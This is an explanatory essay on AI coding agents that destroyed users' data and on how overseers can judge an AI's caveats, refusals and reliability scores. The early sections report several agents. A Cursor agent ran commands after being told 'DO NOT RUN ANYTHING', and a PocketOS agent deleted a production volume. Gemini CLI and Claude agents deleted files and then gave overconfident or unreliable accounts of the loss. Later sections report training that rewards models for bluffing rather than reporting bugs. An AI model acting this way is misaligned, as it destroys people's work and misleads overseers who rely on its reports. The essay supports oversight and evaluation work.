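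Gupta's account drew a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the site frontpage has a copy. The copy quotes the agent's admission, which begins "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". In it, the agent suggested that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". As with PocketOS, the recorded admission came after the user noticed something was wrong.

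The same discussion preserves some of the agent's earlier words. When it found that it couldn't rename the folder, it wrote, "Let's try a different approach," which expresses no doubt about whether the new folder existed. After the first move command, the subfolders were still in their old place, and the agent went on to move them separately. As one commenter pointed out, the first command moves only files, so the leftover subfolders didn't prove that anything had failed, but they were still a good reason to check the destination.

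WinBuzzer says the missing check was a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the result of a command before relying on it. The agent could have listed the new folder before moving anything into it. The listing might have failed as well, because the agent reported that it could see only files inside its project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside. But an agent that can't see a destination has a good reason not to move a user's only copies there. It could have copied one file first and asked Gupta whether it had arrived.

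It isn't clear what happened to the files. According to Gupta, Windows couldn't find the folder, so it renamed each file to the folder's name. Each file overwrote the one before, and only the last survived. WinBuzzer repeats this explanation. The AI Incident Database entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, does too, but adds the word "allegedly".

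Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that Windows refuses to move multiple files to a single file name. Another noted that overwriting would have left a file with the new folder's name, and that the session output showed none. A third suggested that Gemini CLI itself might have deleted the files when it tried to move them out of the project folder.

Gupta had warned readers that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had used AI to help write the technical analysis. Three commenters couldn't find the behaviour he described in the Microsoft documentation he cited, so his analysis of this hallucination may also contain hallucinated claims.

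### A deletion that the agent could undo

In a smaller case from the discussion on frontpage, a user called gpm posted part of a session in which Claude wrote that it would remove an unused function to clear up a warning. It searched for the function and then deleted the whole file. It then wrote, "Oops! I made a mistake. Let me restore the file," and ran an undo command. According to gpm, it did all this without any intervention.

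The undo worked partly by luck. gpm considered the undo command wrong for the purpose, but had told the agent to save a version of the project after every command, so going back one step restored the file. In the extract, the agent expresses no doubt before the deletion. It doesn't clearly make a false assumption either, since it may just have chosen the wrong tool. Comparing the planned change (a whole file) with the stated aim (one function) would have exposed the mistake.

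Another commenter described a case in which the false assumption was visible in advance. GitHub Copilot had garbled a file while editing it, and wrote that it would "simply delete the file and recreate it from memory". It deleted the file but couldn't recreate it, because too little of the original remained in the text available to the model. Someone who read the message in time could have stopped the deletion, and a backup would have made it harmless. Copilot's undo button limited the damage.

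However, an agent's actions don't always match what it says. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to a Cursor agent. The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands.

There are similar reports about newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

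None of these reports shows how often agents fail in this way. The news covers agents that destroy a database and write a dramatic confession, but probably not agents that check the volume and stop.

### What an apology or a halt is worth

An apology can't restore a deleted file, so any practical value in the agent's message lies in what it tells whoever has to repair the damage: the exact command, what it affected, when it ran and what the agent has tried since. The reply that Crane published contains little of this. It mostly lists the rules the agent had broken, although the deletion command contained the volume's ID, which Railway would have needed to look for the data.

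How soon an agent reports a loss also matters. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. A prompt report gives people a chance to act that quickly, but they may lose hours if the agent waits for the user to notice.

Stopping after an error can be more useful than apologising, because further repair attempts may overwrite whatever is left. Gemini CLI ran more commands to recover Gupta's files before it reported them lost. There is no evidence that these commands made things worse, but stopping would have been safer because the cause was unknown.

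Both agents also sounded too sure that the loss was permanent. The PocketOS agent called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible", yet the company got its data back. Gemini CLI wrote "I have lost your data", but in the same message it said that the files had gone to an unknown location and that it wasn't allowed to search outside the project folder, so it couldn't have known that they were gone. A user who believed either statement might have given up on recovering the data too early.

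Models often repeat an error they have just admitted, so an apology gives little assurance about next time. One commenter asked Claude to record each mistake in the instruction file it reads at the start of a session. The results were mixed, and Claude became less predictable as the notes accumulated.

Late recognition is much more useful when the action can be reversed. In gpm's session, the agent noticed its mistake only after deleting the file, but the delay hardly mattered because the deletion could be undone. Most of Crane's proposals would make deletions in other systems easier to reverse or stop them from going through. He wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, limit each token to particular operations and environments, and store backups apart from the data. Unlike procedures that make an agent look for objections before it acts, these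 measures work even if the agent never detects its mistake.

Crane argues that written instructions can't do this job, because they are "advisory, not enforcing". The rule the agent quoted to him also covered only destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, whereas the agent had deleted storage through Railway. The agent treated the rule as covering both, but only after the deletion.

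### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Crane presents the agent's reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". But in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, The Verge advises readers to treat the details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot itself.

An agent produces an explanation like any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. That conversation includes its instructions, its commands, their results and the user's question, so the agent can often describe correctly what it did. The conversation doesn't include the internal computation that led to the command, so when the agent explains why it acted, it draws on much the same record as an outside reader would.

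The PocketOS agent's reply describes both what it did and why. "I didn't read Railway's docs" is about its actions, and a complete log of the session could confirm it. The claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging is about a cause, and the log could support it only if the agent had written something to that effect beforehand. An agent that never considered the difference between environments, or one that treated a working token as permission, could have run the same command. The wording may also have come from the instructions. The reply opens by quoting what appears to be a rule against guessing, so "I guessed" was an obvious way to describe the failure, whatever had caused it.

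Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example of such a mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but internally one pathway had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

The PocketOS reply is unflattering, but that is weak evidence that it is accurate. People rarely confess to something serious without a reason, because they usually have something to lose. A model faces no comparable loss, and Llama 3.3 70B said it had several bad habits that nobody had trained it to have. Crane's question also invited an admission, because it came after an obvious disaster.

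A commenter on frontpage suggests writing an imaginary session in which the model does something strange, then asking the model why it did it. The commenter says the model will offer reasons for actions it never took. This is an anecdote, but anyone with access to a model can try it.

An explanation can still be a useful lead. gpm argued that a model can read a long session much faster than a person, and may notice that a tool cut off some output or never reported a failure. Gemini CLI's suggestion that the folder had never been created gave Gupta something specific to investigate. Its statement that the files had gone to an unknown location was less helpful and conflicts with his later explanation that they had overwritten one another.

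Testing whether a false assumption about staging led the agent to delete the PocketOS volume would require an experiment. Developers could restore the session to the moment before the deletion, in a copy of the system where the agent could do no real damage, and run it many times, adding a note in half the runs that the volume holds production data. If the agent usually deleted the volume without the note and usually left it alone with the note, the false assumption probably contributed to the deletion. If the note made no difference, the agent's explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

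## How much a caveat, check or refusal tells an overseer

An overseer can be a person who reviews a model's work or a program that decides whether to pass it on. The users whose agents deleted their files learned of the mistake from the damage. An overseer needs a warning before the damage happens, and that warning has to appear on most hallucinations but not on too many other outputs.

### Precision and recall

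Suppose a model answers 100 questions and invents 20 of the answers. It attaches a caveat to 15 answers, of which 10 are inventions and 5 are sound. An overseer who treats each caveat as an alarm can work out three figures:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. Here it is 10 out of 15, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of hallucinations that set off an alarm. Here it is 10 out of 20, or 50%.
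- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that set off an alarm. Here it is 5 out of 80, or about 6%.

A model can easily do well on one of these measures at the expense of another. If it hedged all 100 answers, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would fall to 20%. If it hedged only one answer and that answer was an invention, its precision would be 100%, but its recall would be 5%.

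### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

A caveat is either present or absent, but a confidence score lets the overseer choose how low confidence must fall to trigger an alarm. Scores are well calibrated if they match accuracy on average, so that about 70% of the answers marked "70% sure" are right. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

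The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three right answers have confidence scores of 90, 80 and 50, and two wrong answers have scores of 70 and 40. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order stays the same.

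### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. Detectors based on semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4's best score on medical questions was 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

Yona and colleagues ran a simulation to show what these AUROC values mean in practice. They generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. They then adjusted the scores until the calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant withholding 52% of the right answers.

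The table converts this to 1,000 questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Still given | 360 | 50 |
| Withheld | 390 | 200 |

The 5% is a share of all the questions, including the unanswered ones. Of the 410 answers that the user still receives, about 12% are wrong. Used as an alarm, a low score flags 80% of the wrong answers (its recall), but only 34% of the answers it flags and withholds are wrong (its precision).

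With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues say is far above what any reported method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge. If an overseer can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of right answers, the simulated distributions imply that the alarm will catch about 10% of the wrong ones.

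Real models may do better than this simulation. With Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, GPT-5 lost about 14% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, the simulated model would have had to withhold about 38% of its right answers to remove 68% of its wrong ones. Better ways of reading a model's internal activity might also help, although Yona and colleagues doubt that a single internal sign of truth exists for every obscure fact. They recommend publishing the whole curve of errors against right answers kept, because a model with a decent AUROC can still have to withhold many right answers to reach the error rate someone needs.

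### What a filter on caveats would catch

The benchmark of impossible programming requests gives a rough idea of how well a filter on caveats would perform. The 17 open models produced 2,542 responses with ungrounded code, including 70 to solvable requests, and 468 carried a caveat. A filter that stopped every response with a caveat would catch about 18% of the responses with ungrounded code and let through the other 2,074.

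The models also refused about 1,420 of the impossible requests, and an overseer can treat a refusal as an alarm. If refusals count, the overseer got an alarm in about 1,890 (48%) of the roughly 3,960 cases that needed one. Three quarters of those alarms were refusals, which contain no invented code to stop.

Dasu and colleagues didn't count caveats on sound code, so the filter's precision can't be calculated. If the models had put a caveat on 10% of their roughly 1,480 sound answers to solvable requests, the filter would have raised about 148 false alarms, and its precision would be 76%. If they had put one on half of those answers, its precision would be 39%. The figure of 468 is also approximate, because it depends on the benchmark's less reliable behaviour labels.

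### When impossible requests are rare

In the benchmark, 270 of the 361 requests were impossible. The share in ordinary programming is surely much lower, which affects how much an overseer can conclude from a refusal.

Suppose 1% of the requests to a coding tool are impossible and the model refuses at the benchmark's rates of 31% for impossible requests and 1 in 1,547 for solvable ones. Out of 100,000 requests, the model would refuse 310 of the 1,000 impossible ones and about 64 of the 99,000 solvable ones, so about 83% of its refusals would be justified.

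In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are impossible, *r* the refusal rate on those requests and *f* the refusal rate on solvable ones:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

An estimate of *f* based on a single wrongful refusal is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval extends to 0.36%. At that rate, the model would wrongly refuse about 356 of the solvable requests, and only 47% of its refusals would be justified.

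| Share of requests that are impossible | Refusals justified, at the measured false-alarm rate | Refusals justified, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 91% |
| 1% | 83% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 8% |

This interval understates the uncertainty, because the 1,547 responses came from only 91 tasks. All the benchmark's rates may also differ in ordinary use, because its requests came from templates and the results depended on the wording.

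An overseer also learns little from refusals about the most common source of hallucinations in this example, solvable requests, because the models almost never refused them. The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and about 4.5% of the solvable ones. Out of 100,000 requests, that makes 540 hallucinations on impossible requests and about 4,480 on solvable ones, so nearly nine in ten hallucinations would come from solvable requests. The proportion depends on the model, since the hallucination rate on solvable requests ranged from zero for Gemma 4 31B and a few others to 16% for CodeLlama 7B.

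### Detectors that reason first

An overseer can have a second model inspect the output instead of waiting for the first to express doubt. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such detectors work better when they reason before giving a verdict. One detector was Lynx-8B, a model trained to judge whether a supplied document supports an answer.

Reasoning raised Lynx-8B's accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0%, but at its default setting the reasoning version flagged 17.3% of sound answers. When the researchers made the detector strict enough to flag no more than 1% of sound answers, its recall was 35.4% with reasoning and 46.5% without.

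The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinations.

| Lynx-8B setting | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default | 41 | 164 | 20% |
| With reasoning, at most 1% false alarms | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Without reasoning, at most 1% false alarms | 23 | 10 | 71% |

Reasoning pushed the detectors' confidence towards 0 or 100%, even when they were wrong. In one example from the related task of detecting unsafe requests, a model's estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A threshold strict enough to exclude a false alarm like that would also exclude many correct detections. On the same task, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that the researchers had trained themselves caught 13.8% of unsafe requests with reasoning and 40.0% without.

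The effect of reasoning depends on the data and on how many false alarms the overseer accepts. With false alarms limited to 5%, Lynx-8B did slightly better with reasoning than without. On questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without, even with false alarms limited to 1%. Averaging the scores from both modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. On most of the other datasets, the average did about as well as the better mode.

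All these figures use the probability that the detector gave to its verdict. Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and used that number to detect unsafe text. At the 1% limit, recall from the stated numbers averaged 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, while recall from the probabilities averaged 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. On several datasets, recall from the stated numbers was zero. The researchers suggest that models use too few distinct numbers. If hundreds of items get a 95, the overseer has to flag all of them or none.

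The experiment shows that an overseer shouldn't choose a detector by its accuracy alone. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a model's caveats about its own work less useful, because these detectors judged text they hadn't written.

### How training could break the signal

Training can make a model's caveats rarer or more common without changing how often the model invents things. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from examples of which replies people prefer and then scores new replies. If the reward model gives lower scores to replies with caveats, training encourages the language model to leave them out.

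Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models score hedged answers. They took right and wrong answers to the same questions and compared a plain version ("The answer is...") with a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier research in which reward models gave negative scores to phrases that weaken a claim.

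The bias seems fixable. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removed it. The corrected models tended to prefer the unhedged answer on questions where they could already pick out the right answer, and the hedged one where they couldn't. The researchers didn't train any language model with these rewards, so the experiment shows a pressure against caveats but not how many caveats training would remove.

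Developers can also reward models for expressing doubt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training that penalises wrong answers in the same way as Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme. The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at about 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with dedicated training handled unanswerable questions about as well as, or better than, much larger models without that training.

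A badly chosen reward can produce a model that hardly ever warns or one that warns far too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) showed both results in small models. In one task, the model reads a Python function and either says that it is correct or says that it has a bug and gives an input on which it fails. A program can confirm the second claim by running the function on that input. To imitate a bug that the tests miss, the answer "correct" was rewarded without any check, so the model was always rewarded for bluffing that a faulty function was correct.

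Suppose 70% of the model's failing inputs are valid. If a valid input and the word "correct" both earn 1 point, then reporting a bug earns 0.7 on average and bluffing earns 1, so training favours the bluff. If a valid input earns 1.5 points, reporting a bug earns 1.05 and training favours honesty. More generally, honesty should survive when:

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Here *p* is the share of the model's bug reports that the checker accepts before this training starts, *r* is the reward for a valid report and *b* is the reward for the unchecked claim.

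The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions that covered code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They say a run has collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases that call for it. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Runs with a ratio below 1 did, unless the model's reports improved quickly enough during training to make honesty worthwhile. On the logic puzzles, the order of training also mattered. Three runs that began with a high reward that was later reduced stayed at least 67% honest, whereas runs with the lower reward from the start ended at 47% or less.

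Rewarding bug reports much more heavily in training caused false alarms. When the reward ratio was 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, but when it was 2, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training.

In the mathematics condition, "I don't know" always earned points. A right answer earned 1 point and the starting model answered about 70% of the problems correctly, so a reward above 0.7 points for "I don't know" would favour never answering. Depending on the size of that reward, the models either kept answering or largely stopped. If a model had largely stopped, an overseer who saw it decline a question would learn nothing about that question.

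In some of the logic-puzzle runs, a simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training, could still identify the true answer from that activity after the model had learned to bluff. This suggests that anyone with access to the activity might detect what the model no longer reported. However, the models were small and the rewards deliberately simple, and it isn't clear whether the result carries over to large commercial models.

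Yona and colleagues report that earlier researchers trained models to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability did not carry over to hallucinations.

### Blocking hedged output

Dasu and colleagues suggest using a model's own caveats to decide whether to accept its code. The case for this is strongest when code runs automatically and its effects are hard to reverse. If the model has written that a package may not exist, there is little reason to install it without looking it up first, since a short delay does much less harm than malware would.

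A caveat filter would also catch some errors that a package lookup can't, since most of the hedged replies were false only in what they claimed about the code. According to Dasu and colleagues, a registry or import check can flag 47% of all hallucinations. Adding a caveat filter to a perfect check would raise that share to about 59%.

Blocking also discards hedged answers that are right, or that a user could easily have corrected. It may even make caveats a weaker signal. If developers later train the model on which of its outputs the filter accepted, the model loses its reward when it adds a caveat but may still earn it for a confident fabrication. This is an inference from the reward experiments, none of which included such a filter, but it is a good reason to keep a filter's decisions out of the training data.

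### Sending it for review

A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a review than when it blocks the answer, because it takes some of a reviewer's time but the user still gets the answer. The workload of reviewing refusals looks manageable, since the 100,000 requests in the earlier example produced about 374 refusals, most of them justified.

Caveats could produce far more work for reviewers. If 18% of hallucinations carry a caveat, as in the benchmark, and 10% of sound answers do too, then out of 100,000 requests reviewers would receive about 920 hallucinations and 9,450 sound answers. Only about 9% of the items they received would contain a hallucination. The same two rates gave a precision of 76% in the benchmark because most requests there were impossible. Before sending every caveat to a person, a company would need to measure how often its model adds caveats to sound answers.

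Evidence from outside the model can reduce the number of cases an overseer has to review. A program could look up each doubtful package or version and pass on only the cases that remain unclear. *RCL* (2026) proposes a similar approach for code that depends on a company's private software. Its method estimates reliability from the structure of the existing code and how new the names are, because a model's stated confidence is unreliable for interfaces it has never seen.

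A model's checks are more useful to a reviewer than its caveats if the log records the lookup and its result, because the reviewer can repeat the lookup and get the same answer. The model's decision to look something up is much less informative, since an agent may have instructions to look up everything.

### Treating an exhausted budget as a warning

Dasu and colleagues propose treating an exhausted token limit as a warning. Most of the empty replies came on theoretical impossibilities, which supports the proposal, but MiniMax-M3 ran out of tokens at least as often on solvable requests, which weakens it. The proposal looks weaker still when impossible requests are rare.

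Suppose 1% of requests are impossible. At the benchmark's rates, an empty reply from this model lowers the chance that the request is impossible from 1% to about 0.8%. Even if every impossible request were of the theoretical kind, the chance would rise only to about 1.6%. The system should therefore tell the user that the model didn't finish, not that the task can't be done. It also shouldn't quietly pass the request to a weaker model that is more likely to invent an answer.

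### What to make of silence

Most of the output that reaches an overseer carries no caveat, check or refusal, but their absence is not a reliable sign that the model found nothing wrong. In the example with 100,000 requests, about 5% of all replies contained a hallucination. Among replies with neither a caveat nor a refusal, the share was still about 4%, even assuming the model never hedged a sound answer.

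When a caveat, check or refusal doesn't show whether an answer is right, an overseer can't always rely on the model's internal confidence instead. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes two solutions that CodeLlama wrote to the same task with similar average token confidence. One passed the tests, and the other failed because it compared only neighbouring elements of a list.

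An overseer should therefore treat a silent reply as unchecked and give it the same lookups and tests as one with a caveat. Where that is impractical, checking a random sample of silent replies would at least show how many hallucinations are getting through. It would also reveal changes in the model's behaviour, such as caveats becoming rarer after an update while the number of hallucinations stayed the same.
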